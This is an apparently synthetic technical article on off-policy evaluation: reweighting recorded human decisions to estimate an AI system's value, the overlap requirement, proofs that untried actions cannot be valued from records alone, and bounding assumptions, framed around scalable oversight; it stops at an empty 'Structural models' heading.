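# Evaluating AI plans that humans never tried: the overlap requirement and its limits

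## How past decisions are reweighted to evaluate a new decision-maker

Off-policy evaluation is the statistical task of estimating how well a decision-maker would have done, using only records of decisions that somebody else made. Suppose a hospital has records of thousands of patients, with the treatment each doctor chose and the result, and an AI system would have chosen differently for many of them. The hospital wants to know how many patients would have recovered if the system had chosen their treatments. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a website can likewise use its logs to estimate the revenue from a new rule for selecting ads, which avoids an expensive and slow experiment on real users. In medicine, the objection to experimenting is more often ethical.

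The question matters more when the AI system may be more capable than the people supervising it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) observes that widely used training methods depend on a human's ability to judge whether an AI's output is correct or valuable. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight, and much of the work that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys tries to help the evaluator judge, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge. Overseers can also use recorded outcomes. An overseer who cannot tell from reading a treatment plan whether it is good can still look up what happened to patients when doctors followed it, but only to the extent that doctors did follow it.

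### The weighted average

Each entry in a record has three parts: a situation x (what the decision-maker knew about the case), an action a, and an outcome y, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Whoever chose the actions followed a *logging policy* μ, where μ(a | x) is the probability of taking action a in situation x, called the action's *propensity*. A human logging policy usually comes from training, habit and circumstance, and nobody wrote it down. The new decision-maker, usually an AI system, follows a *target policy* π, where π(a | x) is its probability of taking a in x. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if all decisions followed that policy.

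A record shows the outcome of the action somebody took but not of the alternatives, so the outcome we need is missing wherever the target policy would have acted differently. Evaluating that policy means answering what Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, call a counterfactual question: what would have happened if the target policy had been in use when the data were collected? The answer applies to the future only if the mix of situations and the effects of the actions stay the same.

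In a hypothetical record of 1,000 cases, people chose plan A 800 times, with 400 successes (a rate of 0.5), and plan B 200 times, with 140 successes (a rate of 0.7). The value of their policy is its overall success rate, 540 / 1,000 = 0.54. A target policy that always picks B agrees with them in only 200 cases. Because people picked B one time in five, each B case stands in for five cases and gets a weight of 5, while each A case gets a weight of 0. The weighted count of successes is 140 × 5 = 700, so the estimated value of the target policy is 700 / 1,000 = 0.70.

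If the target policy sometimes chooses each plan, both A and B records get nonzero weights. For a policy that chooses each plan with probability 0.5, each A record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each B record gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted successes total 250 + 350 = 600, which gives an estimated value of 0.60. This is halfway between the two plans' success rates, as it should be for a policy that chooses them equally often.

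In general the *importance weight* of a record is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the propensity of that action, and the estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes:

estimated V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Reweighting goes back at least to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to sample some people than others. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018) describes it as selecting the recorded cases that match what the new policy recommends.

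To see why it works, write q(x, a) for the true average outcome of action a in situation x. In that situation, the average of weight times outcome over the record is

Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × q(x, a)

= Σₐ π(a | x) × q(x, a)

The record contains action a in situation x with frequency μ(a | x), and the weight divides by μ(a | x). The two cancel, leaving the average outcome that the target policy would get in x. Averaging over situations gives the target policy's value, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples. If the target policy may take an action whose propensity μ(a | x) is zero, the corresponding term is zero times something divided by zero, and the record contains no outcomes for that action to use instead.

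In the example with plans A and B, the weighting seems needlessly complicated, since 0.70 is just the success rate of B. It is more useful when people's choices depended on the situation. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example with 20 patients, some of whom received a heart transplant. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, and of the 7 who did not, 3 died. The ratio of the two death rates is 1.26, which makes transplants look harmful. But 12 of the 20 patients were in critical condition, and these patients received a heart with probability 0.75, against 0.5 for the rest. To estimate the deaths had nobody received a transplant, we give each of the 4 untreated non-critical patients, of whom 1 died, a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and each of the 3 untreated critical patients, of whom 2 died, a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4. That makes 2 + 8 = 10 deaths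 among 20 patients. The same calculation for a policy of giving everybody a transplant also yields 10 deaths. The apparent harm arose entirely because doctors were more likely to give hearts to the sickest patients.

### Three conditions

Hernán and Robins treat this kind of analysis as an attempt to interpret ordinary records as if the actions had been assigned at random within each type of situation. This requires three conditions, which they call "often heroic".

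*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the action the analyst has in mind. Suppose the analyst wants to evaluate transplants by surgeons who have already done at least ten, but every surgeon in the record had done between five and nine. The record then has many entries marked "transplant" but no outcomes of the treatment in question. The same problem arises if the target policy's "plan B" differs in some important way from what people did under that name.

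*Exchangeability* means that no hidden cause influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors prefer to give hearts to non-smokers and the files do not mention smoking, the treated patients would have done better even without the transplant, and no weighting by the recorded variables can remove the difference. Decision-makers often knew things that they did not record. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* lists human operators who overrule an automated system as one practical source of this problem. We cannot test exchangeability from the record alone, because the test would need the outcomes of actions that people did not take.

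*Positivity*, or overlap, requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take in the same situation. In symbols, if π(a | x) > 0 then μ(a | x) > 0. The reverse need not hold. People may have taken actions that the target policy never takes, and those records get a weight of zero, as the 800 A records did above. But the estimate would be ruined if everybody in the record chose A and the target policy picked B. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, point out that this requirement is weaker than the more familiar one that every treatment be possible for every type of patient. A target policy that stays close to existing practice can satisfy it even where some treatments never occur.

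Unlike exchangeability, positivity can be partly checked in the data. An analyst can see whether the relevant actions occur in each type of situation, although an action may be missing by chance when there are few cases of that type.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. In the example of plans A and B, suppose that people used B only for the cases they recognised as easy, which were 20% of the total, and that B would have succeeded in 40% of the hard ones. The true value of always choosing B is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is worse than what the people achieved. The estimate of 0.70 is far too high because difficulty was a hidden cause. Recording difficulty would remove the hidden cause, but positivity would then fail because nobody had ever used B on a hard case. In general, describing each situation in more detail makes it more plausible that the record omits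 nothing important, but it also makes it harder to find every action in every kind of situation.

When all three conditions hold, the value of the target policy is *identified*, meaning that only one value is compatible with the assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data. Otherwise, several values may fit, however many records there are. Hernán and Robins show that if the data on their 20 patients are treated as ordinary hospital records, and nothing is assumed about hidden causes, the transplant could be harmful, useless or beneficial.

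When people made the past decisions, no propensities were recorded, so the analyst has to estimate them from the data on those decisions, usually by fitting a model of who received what. Errors in that model lead to errors in the weights. A website that randomises its ads can avoid this problem by storing the exact propensity with every entry.

### How much data is left after weighting

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With the numbers above, the standard error of the estimate of 0.70 (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.055, more than three times the standard error of 0.016 for the people's own value of 0.54. Agarwal and Kakade show that the variance of the weighted estimate grows roughly with the square of the weights. They also give an error bound that requires knowing only the largest of the weights, w_max. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the error stays below w_max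 × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, with a largest weight of 5 and δ at 5%, the bound is about 0.21, which is too wide to establish that B beats the people's mixture. They describe this bound as crude and then give a sharper one that uses the variance.

Analysts commonly summarise the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give roughly the same precision:

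effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the policy that always picks B, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 25) = 200, the number of B records. For the coin-tossing policy, it is 640. If people had chosen B only once in the 1,000 cases, the single B record would have a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size for the always-B policy would be 1, and the estimated value would be 0 or 1 depending on how that one case went. This is a near violation of positivity, meaning that the propensity is above zero but a realistic record holds almost no examples of the choice. The problem is worse for plans with many steps, because the weights of the steps multiply.

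The formula for effective sample size is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 technical report by Kong. They find that its derivation, for a version of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, relies on several approximations that fail even in toy problems. The result always lies between 1 and the number of records, so it cannot show that an estimator's variance is infinite. The formula also doesn't use the outcomes, although the same weights can work well for one outcome and terribly for another. It doesn't account for actions missing from the record either. A policy that chose B half the time and some unrecorded plan C the other half would also get an effective sample size of 200.

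A more sophisticated calculation can't get much more out of the same records unless one assumes that outcomes follow some pattern. Wang reports a result, obtained with Agarwal and Dudík, that no estimator can beat plain weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case if situations vary richly and one assumes only that average outcomes lie within known bounds.

### Outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

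An *outcome model* m(x, a), fitted to the record, predicts the outcome of an action from features of the situation and the action. The estimated value of the target policy is its average predicted outcome, (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a), which uses no propensities. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, list direct method, regression adjustment and imputation as names for this approach. Because it never divides by a small probability, its estimates vary much less from sample to sample. But the model may be wrong. If it is a straight line and the true relation is strongly curved, more data of the same kind will not remove the error. Dudík and colleagues add that the analyst typically fits the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate for the actions people favoured and poor for the ones the new policy would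 take. An outcome model also produces a prediction for an action that nobody tried. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* accordingly allows extrapolation from a model to replace positivity, but Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption that the model extrapolates accurately "strong and unverifiable".

The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and adds a correction, which is the importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded cases:

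estimated V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ [yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Suppose that the model wrongly predicts a success rate of 0.6 for plan B. The 140 successes exceed the prediction by 0.4 each and the 60 failures fall short by 0.6 each, a net error of 20. Weighting by 5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.10, which brings the estimate back to 0.70. Now suppose that the model is right, at 0.7, but the analyst believes that people chose B 25% of the time, so the weight is 4. Plain weighting would give 0.56. The doubly robust estimate remains 0.70, because a correct model's errors sum to zero whatever the weight. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. With both mistakes at once the estimate is 0.68, but larger mistakes could produce a much larger error. Statisticians developed the method for incomplete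 data from the 1970s onwards. Dudík and colleagues applied it to policy evaluation, and in their experiments it had lower variance than existing techniques. If an action never appears in the record, however, there are no errors to weight, and the estimate for that action is the outcome model's uncorrected prediction.

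## Proofs that records alone cannot value an untried action

Suppose an AI system picks plan B in a random 60% of cases and plan C, which nobody in the record ever used, in the other 40%. As in the earlier example, the record has 800 cases of plan A (400 successes) and 200 of plan B (140 successes). Suppose also that people chose between A and B by a lottery with known odds, so that there are no hidden causes, the propensities are certain, and only the outcomes of C are missing.

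### Two worlds with the same record

Two worlds can agree on everything about A and B, including their success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, while C always succeeds in the first world and always fails in the second. Since nobody chooses C, any given record has the same probability in both worlds.

The AI system's value does differ between the two worlds. B contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in both. C adds 0.40 in the first and nothing in the second, so the total is either 0.82 or 0.42. People achieved 0.54, so the system is much better than they are in the first world and clearly worse in the second.

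An estimator is a rule that turns a record into a number. Given the same record, it returns the same number e in both worlds. The true values are 0.40 apart, so e must differ from at least one of them by at least 0.20.

The general argument is the same. Write s for the *unsupported share*, the fraction of the target policy's decisions that have zero propensity, and let outcomes range from y_min to y_max. In the first world every untried action yields y_max, and in the second every untried action yields y_min. Then

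V₁ − V₂ = s × (y_max − y_min)

|e − V₁| + |e − V₂| ≥ V₁ − V₂

so the larger of the two errors is at least ½ × s × (y_max − y_min)

This bound does not depend on the number of records. The estimate e can vary with the sample and with any random numbers the estimator uses, but it has the same probability distribution in both worlds, so the bound also holds for the average size of the error. With unlimited data, the best an analyst can do is match the bound by answering 0.62, halfway between the two values.

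Assigning probabilities to the two worlds doesn't help either. The record is equally likely in both, so an overseer who starts with even odds should still have even odds after a million cases.

Few real plans always succeed or always fail, but the same argument works for two worlds with less extreme success rates, though the error is smaller. If medical knowledge establishes that C succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time, the two values are 0.08 apart and the unavoidable error falls to 0.04. That range has to come from evidence other than the recorded outcomes, or from an assumption that connects C to something people did. The proof shows that records alone don't determine the value of C, which may still be knowable by other means.

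The argument also covers situations that never occurred in the logs. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) gives an example in which every recorded outcome is 0, and the new policy operates in an unrecorded situation where the outcome could be 0 or 1. Two systems can therefore produce identical logs even though the new policy's value differs by one between them.

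An overseer may only need to know which of two policies is better, which is sometimes easier than finding the value of either. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li 2026), a working paper on AI agents that choose between software tools, proves that the record determines the difference in value between two policies if and only if both give every untried action the same probability in each situation. Suppose a rival system picks A in 60% of cases and C in 40%. The first system is then better by 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.12, however well C works, because C contributes equally to both. But people never used C, so its unknown value does not cancel when the first system is compared with them, and the system's advantage over them could be anything from −0.12 to 0.28.

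### What the weighted estimates report

The usual formulas still return a number for this system, without any warning. Each B record gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and each A record a weight of 0, so the weighted estimate is 140 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.42. This is the true value in the world where C always fails. C has no records, so it adds nothing to the sum, just as if it had always failed.

Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes this *self-normalised estimator* as a standard tool that reduces variance but introduces a bias that vanishes in large samples. Here the weights sum to 600, and the estimate is 420 / 600 = 0.70, the success rate of B. Analysts who divide this way assume, in effect, that C does as well as the system's other choices do on average. The estimate would still be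 0.70 if the system picked C in 99% of cases. If a system used its new plans only for hard cases, the self-normalised estimate would reflect only its results on the easy ones.

So the system scores below the people's 0.54 under one formula and above it under the other. The first formula also depends on how the analyst codes the outcomes. Suppose success counts as 0 and failure as −1. This subtracts 1 from every outcome and should change nothing of substance. The 60 failures of B, each with a weight of 3, now give an estimate of −180 / 1,000 = −0.18.

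| Coding of outcomes | People | AI system, weighted | AI system, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1, failure 0 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Success 0, failure −1 | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.30 |

The weighted estimate makes the system look worse than the people with the first coding and better with the second. Missing outcomes count as 0 in both cases, but in the second coding 0 means success. The second estimate, −0.18, therefore corresponds to 0.82 on the original scale, which is the value in the world where C always succeeds.

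Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found that the way losses are coded can matter even when every action has a positive propensity, if the record is small. In their example there are k situations and k actions, the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, and the loss is −2 for the one right action and −1 for the others (lower is better). If no situation occurs twice in the record, a rule that copies every recorded action gets an estimated loss of −k or less, although no rule can truly do better than −2. If 2 is added to every loss, a rule that avoids every recorded action gets a perfect estimated loss of 0. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend self-normalised estimates partly because adding a constant to every loss shifts these estimates by the same constant. However, their proof that the estimates converge to the truth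 assumes full support, meaning that every action has a positive propensity. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) finds that without full support the bias remains even in unlimited data, and that maximising the self-normalised estimate can push a learned policy to the edge of the recorded actions and beyond.

The one warning sign in the weights is their average, which would be 1 in a large record with correct propensities and full overlap. Here it is 0.6, and the shortfall of 0.4 is the unsupported share.

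### Choosing a policy with unlimited data

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derive the bias of the weighted estimate for any policy. With q(x, a) again standing for the true average outcome, it is

bias = −(average over x) Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a), summing over the actions a that are untried in x

For the system above, this bias is −0.4 times the success rate of C. More records reduce the random error of the estimate but not the bias.

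The bias does more damage when an algorithm uses the estimates to select the best of many policies. Consider any collection of policies that includes the logging policy. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that there is a distribution of outcomes under which the algorithm, even with infinite data, can select a policy that falls short of the best one by at least the range of outcomes times the largest unsupported share in the collection. Their proof gives every recorded action the worst possible outcome and every untried action the best. Suppose recorded actions always yield 0.1 and untried ones 1. A policy that makes half of its choices among untried actions has a true value of 0.55, but its estimated value is 0.05. The algorithm therefore selects the logging policy, whose value is 0.1, and falls short by 0.45.

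The paper's illustration of the theorem uses outcomes between −1 and 0, where the error favours untried actions. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried actions at least 60% of the time, the algorithm may return it instead of the good one, however much data there is. At exactly 60%, the untried choices could all yield −1 and contribute −0.6 to the policy's value, while the recorded choices contribute the remaining −0.1. The weighted estimate omits the −0.6, so the bad policy also appears to be worth −0.1. The printed proof works only if outcomes are never negative. It has to be reversed to cover this illustration, with recorded actions given the best outcome and untried ones the worst. A single policy that chooses untried actions often enough can cause the problem, so adding more candidates to the search can make the result worse.

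### New actions and the doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator replaces the silent zero with a prediction from an outcome model. London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, analyse what happens when the target policy can take actions that did not exist when the data were collected, such as recommending newly released music or films. They assume that the logging policy's propensities are known exactly and that it gave every older action some chance. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is then

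bias = (average over x) Σ π(a | x) × [m(x, a) − q(x, a)], summing over the new actions a

where m is the outcome model. Its errors on older actions drop out, but its errors on new actions remain in full.

Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C, but C's true success rate is 0.3. The correction restores B's contribution to 0.42. C contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 instead of 0.12, so the estimate is 0.78 when the true value is 0.54.

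Fitting the model more carefully to the same record doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states that "squared loss cannot identify an unsupported action". Analysts commonly fit an outcome model by minimising its squared errors on the recorded cases, and none of those cases involve C. A model that predicts 0 for C can therefore fit the record exactly as well as one that predicts 1. The fitted model's prediction for C depends on the model's form and the features that describe C.

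London and Joachims show that the bias would disappear in large samples if the model's average error on the target policy's choices also disappeared, and they give an upper bound on that error. An analyst can measure some terms of the bound, including the model's error on the recorded cases and the difference between the old choices and the new ones. But another term is the smallest combined error that any model of the chosen type could achieve on both sets of choices. Computing it would require the outcomes of the new actions, so the analyst has to assume it is small.

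### True zeros and near violations

These proofs assume that C had a propensity of exactly zero. If people had chosen C with a probability of one in a thousand, the impossibility results would not apply, although the record might still contain no instance of C. Statisticians call a true zero a *structural* violation of positivity. According to *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023), a structural violation will not improve "even with an infinite sample size", whereas a *practical* violation arises from chance or a small dataset. True zeros often come from fixed rules. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, cites clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show certain ads outside set criteria.

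With a propensity of 0.001, a record of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no cases of C. A record of 100,000 cases would contain about 100, enough to estimate C's success rate with a standard error of about 0.05. Each of these 100 would have a weight of 400 for the AI system, so the estimate is possible but needs a lot of data. With a propensity of zero, even 100 million cases would leave the worst-case error at 0.20. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proves that informative records can become exponentially rare as the number of steps in a plan grows, so for long plans a propensity near zero can be almost as bad as zero.

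A record without C isn't enough to tell which kind of violation it is; one also has to know why nobody chose C. *Positivity* (2022) presents a sample in which one group of people never has a particular treatment value, and describes two populations that could have produced it. The group's probability of having that value is 0 in one population and 0.01 in the other, where the value is missing from the sample by chance. After 1,000 cases without C, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that C's propensity is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

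The reason C is missing from the records also affects what to expect from it. Sachdeva and colleagues note that in practice logging policies tend to exclude actions with poor results, so someone who knows that experts considered and rejected C has reason to expect it to do poorly. That inference doesn't hold if C is missing because nobody had ever thought of it.

### Propensity models that hide zeros

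The model that an analyst fits to estimate people's propensities can conceal a true zero. Such models often produce their probabilities with a *softmax* function, which turns a score f(x, a) for each action into

fitted μ(a | x) = exp(f(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(f(x, b))

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every action on the list gets a propensity above zero, even one the hospital forbids. A program that checks for overlap by looking for zero propensities will therefore find none.

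Analysts usually look for very small propensities. *Regression and Causality* (2020) mentions 0.01 as a possible threshold for a treatment with two options, but warns that violations may stay hidden if the data lack some combinations of patient characteristics. A poorly chosen model can also produce propensities that look acceptable. Suppose a rule forbids giving a certain drug to the 10% of a hospital's patients who have kidney failure, and doctors give it to 30% of the others. The files record kidney failure, but the analyst's model leaves it out and gives every patient a propensity of 0.27.

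Now the analyst evaluates a policy of giving the drug to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.27, or about 3.7, and the average weight over all patients is exactly 1. Neither the size of the weights nor their average suggests a problem. If the drug works for 80% of the other patients but would work for only 20% of those with kidney failure, the true value of the policy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The estimate is 0.80 because it is based only on the other patients' outcomes. The analyst could have found the problem by counting the treated patients in each group or asking the doctors about their rules. In Li's simulations, the logs store the exact probability of every action, so the evaluation program can detect a zero and report that the value is not identified.

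Sachdeva and colleagues point out that learned policies often end in a softmax, which gives every action at least a tiny probability. Strict overlap would therefore require people to have had some chance of taking every action in every situation. Violating this requirement does little harm if the policy's total probability on untried actions is tiny, since the worst-case error is proportional to that probability, but it matters when the policy often chooses untried actions.

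### Where a stronger system's gains lie

An AI system can outperform people by choosing better among the things they already did. Always choosing B is worth 0.70 against their 0.54, and the record can show this. The most that any policy can achieve in this way is to take the best recorded action in every situation. Call the value of doing so V_rec, which is 0.70 in the example. For any policy π,

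V(π) − V_rec ≤ (average over x) Σ π(a | x) × [q(x, a) − best recorded q in x], summing over the actions a that are untried in x

because choices among recorded actions can never add anything above V_rec. For the system that uses C in 40% of cases, the difference is 0.4 × (success rate of C − 0.7), which lies between −0.28 and +0.12. Anything by which a system surpasses the best use of recorded actions therefore depends on outcomes that the record doesn't contain.

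An overseer can avoid the problem by confining the system to recorded actions. Sachdeva and colleagues analyse a version of this that sets the probability of each untried action to zero and scales up the rest. The system in the example would then always choose B, and its value would be identified as 0.70, so the self-normalised estimate was correct for the confined system. But the confined system can never choose an untried plan, even when that plan is the best one for a situation and the record contains many similar plans in similar situations.

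Some training methods build this restriction in. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) train a coordinator that decides which of several AI agents to call next. Each update multiplies an action's current probability by at most 2, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. They start from a policy that gives every available action the same probability, so none is missing, whereas a record of human decisions may omit some actions.

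Li's simulated office tasks suggest how much utility a policy can lose when it is confined to logged actions. A learned policy achieved an average utility (task success minus costs and penalties) of 0.512 when the logs covered every tool, but 0.363 when three useful tools never appeared in the logs and the policy had to do without them. Hand-written rules that did use those tools scored 0.497, which Li could measure because the simulator can run any policy. The value of those rules could not be identified from the logs without the three tools in any of the five runs.

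Li also tests a less restrictive fallback, which keeps the new system's choice if it matches an existing policy's or if the logs support both choices, and otherwise uses the existing policy's choice. In five runs on public tool-selection tasks with some actions deliberately left out of the logs, the fallback's difference from the existing policy was identifiable every time, but the statistical margins were too wide to certify an improvement in any run. The fallback also rejects any action the logs don't support unless the existing policy would have chosen it, so it blocks untried improvements as well as mistakes.

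## Assumptions under which an untried action can be valued

The AI system from the proofs above picks plan B in 60% of cases and plan C, which nobody had tried, in the other 40%. Its value is 0.42 + 0.4c, where c is C's unknown success rate. The people in the record achieved 0.54, so the system beats them if c is above 0.30. The recorded outcomes don't determine c, so any claim about the system's value must rest partly on what else the overseer knows or believes about C. Stronger assumptions give narrower answers but are more likely to be wrong, so an overseer should start with the weakest and move to stronger ones only until the question is settled.

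### Bounds from the range of outcomes

The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. For success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, this gives the range of 0.42 to 0.82 from the proofs. The economist Charles Manski derived such bounds for treatment effects in 1990, and they are now called Manski bounds. When data and assumptions fix a range for a quantity but not a single value, statisticians call this *partial identification*.

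Khan and colleagues give the general recipe. They split the target policy's value into a part from actions that people sometimes took and a part from actions that people never took. Weighting estimates the supported part, and the range of outcomes bounds the rest. With s for the unsupported share,

supported part + s × y_min ≤ V(π) ≤ supported part + s × y_max

In the example, the people's 0.54 lies inside the range, so we can't tell whether the system would do better than they did. Whether we can tell depends on how often the system uses C. If it picked C in a share s of cases and B in the rest, its worst-case value would be 0.7 × (1 − s), which is above 0.54 as long as s is below about 23%. A system that used C in 10% of cases would be worth between 0.63 and 0.73. It would beat the people even if C failed every time, because choosing B over A gains more than C's failures could lose. A system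 that always picked C could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

Even when the bounds don't settle a comparison, they show what would settle it. An overseer may be confident that C's success rate exceeds 0.30 without knowing what the rate is.

### Smoothness across situations

A common way to narrow the range is to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose doctors have used plan B only on patients with a severity score of 0.5 or less, and the AI system would also use it on sicker patients. B succeeded in 70% of patients with a score of 0.5, so it would be surprising if it hardly ever worked at 0.51.

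Khan and colleagues put a number on this expectation. They assume that an action's average outcome never changes faster than some rate L as the situation changes:

|q(x₁, a) − q(x₂, a)| ≤ L × dist(x₁, x₂)

where dist measures how different two situations are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With L = 1, B's success rate at severity 0.7 can differ by at most 0.2 from its rate at 0.5, so it lies between 0.50 and 0.90. At severity 1 it could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1. The range widens with the distance from the cases that doctors actually treated with B, whereas a fitted outcome model would return a single number at any distance.

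Every situation x′ in which people tried the action yields such a range, and the true average has to lie in all of them. Therefore

lower bound at x = the largest value of q(x′, a) − L × dist(x, x′)

upper bound at x = the smallest value of q(x′, a) + L × dist(x, x′)

Averaging these bounds over the target policy's unsupported choices gives bounds on what those choices contribute to its value.

Khan and colleagues prove that also requiring B's success rates in untried situations, such as 0.7 and 1, to be similar to each other doesn't tighten the bounds. The route from 0.5 to 1 through 0.7 is never shorter than the direct one, so the indirect bound is never tighter. They can therefore use a simple formula instead of solving an optimisation problem whose number of constraints grows with the square of the number of records. The formula doesn't work under some other assumptions, for example if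 one assumes both smoothness and that outcomes only ever rise with certain features.

The bounds are also the tightest possible under the assumption, so an analyst who knew only L could not narrow them even with unlimited data. But estimating them accurately can take many records. Khan and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimated bound can shrink no faster than about n^(−2/(k+2)), where n is the number of records and k is the number of features that describe a situation. To halve the typical error, an analyst needs about 8 times as many records with one feature and about 1,000 times as many with eight. Halving the error of the plain Manski bounds takes only 4 times as many.

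The harder problem is choosing L. It must be at least as large as the steepest change seen where people did use B, since a smaller value would contradict the record. But Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may be much less smooth where nobody tried the action. Doctors may have stopped using B at 0.5 because they expected it to fail beyond that point. The researchers advise finding how large L could be before the policy stopped meeting a standard set in advance, rather than committing to one value. In the example, B's success rate at severity 0.7 must be above 0.54 if L is below 0.8. Someone who knows the disease can then judge whether a steeper decline is plausible.

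None of this helps with plan C, because the formulas start from situations in which people tried the action, and nobody has tried C. Even if we assume that C's success rate changes gradually from patient to patient, C could still work for everybody or for nobody.

A more recent method has the same limit. Tamano proposes calculating weights from an earlier situation instead of the current one. Suppose a hospital gives a drug only to patients whose blood pressure today is above a threshold. Patients with the same reading yesterday may be on either side of the threshold today, so given yesterday's reading, all of them had some chance of receiving the drug. A doubly robust estimate with these weights is unbiased if the outcome model's error depends only on the action and yesterday's reading. This assumption is weaker than requiring the model to be right. But the model's error for patients below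 the threshold can't be measured from the record, and a drug that nobody received still has zero probability given yesterday's reading.

### Order and smoothness across actions

To value an action that nobody has tried, one has to relate it to other actions. Suppose the overseer assumes that C's success rate is within 0.2 of B's. Then c lies between 0.50 and 0.90, the system is worth between 0.62 and 0.78, and it does better than the people anywhere in that range. Even if the assumption is wrong, this conclusion holds unless C's success rate is more than 0.40 below B's.

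Khan and colleagues leave smoothness across actions to future work. Two economists had already studied assumptions of this type. In *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, Manski (2023) considers doses that no trial has tested. Drug approval trials typically compare one dose with a placebo or an existing therapy. The standard analysis treats the arms of a trial as qualitatively different, so the analyst learns nothing about one dose from the results for another. This is sensible for unrelated drugs but discards information about doses of the same drug, because both benefit and side effects usually increase with the dose, or at least don't decrease.

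Suppose a trial finds that a cancer returns in 40% of patients without the drug and 20% at dose 2, while serious side effects rise from 5% to 25%. Nobody tested dose 1. If any patient whom a low dose protects would also be protected by a higher dose, and likewise for harm, then at dose 1 the cancer returns in between 20% and 40% of patients, and between 5% and 25% have serious side effects. Dose 1 could therefore be as effective as dose 2 with no more side effects than no drug, or as harmful as dose 2 with no benefit. This matters in practice because modelling that Manski cites suggests that the doses tested in recent immunotherapy trials could be cut by at least half without losing efficacy. For dose 3, which is above the tested range, the same assumption implies only that the cancer returns in at most 20% of patients and that at least 25% have serious side effects.

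If plan C were a dose between A and B, and a higher dose never reduced the chance of success, its success rate would lie between 0.50 and 0.70 and the system's value between 0.62 and 0.70. The overseer needs only an ordering for this, not a number like 0.2 or L, but many new plans have no natural place in an order.

Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, adds an assumption about the curvature of demand. His data come from an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electricity grid at one of four prices: 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. He asks which of fifteen prices, in steps of 2.5 thousand, a planner should offer. He assumes that fewer households buy as the price rises, and that each further step down in price attracts at least as many additional buyers as the previous one.

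Simplified numbers show how such assumptions limit the outcome at an untried price. Suppose that 96% of households accept a free connection, 30% buy at 15 thousand and 10% buy at 25 thousand. Because the demand curve bends in only one direction, the share who buy at 10 thousand is at most 52%, the value on the straight line between the points at 0 and 15. It is at least 40%, the value on the line through the points at 15 and 25, extended to the left. The planner in Higbee's main analysis values each connection at the full price of 35 thousand and pays the subsidy, so the net benefit per household is the price charged times the share who buy. At 15 thousand, the best tried price, the net benefit is 4.5 thousand. At 10 thousand it is between 4.0 and 5.2 thousand, so the untried price could be slightly better or slightly worse.

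### Structural models

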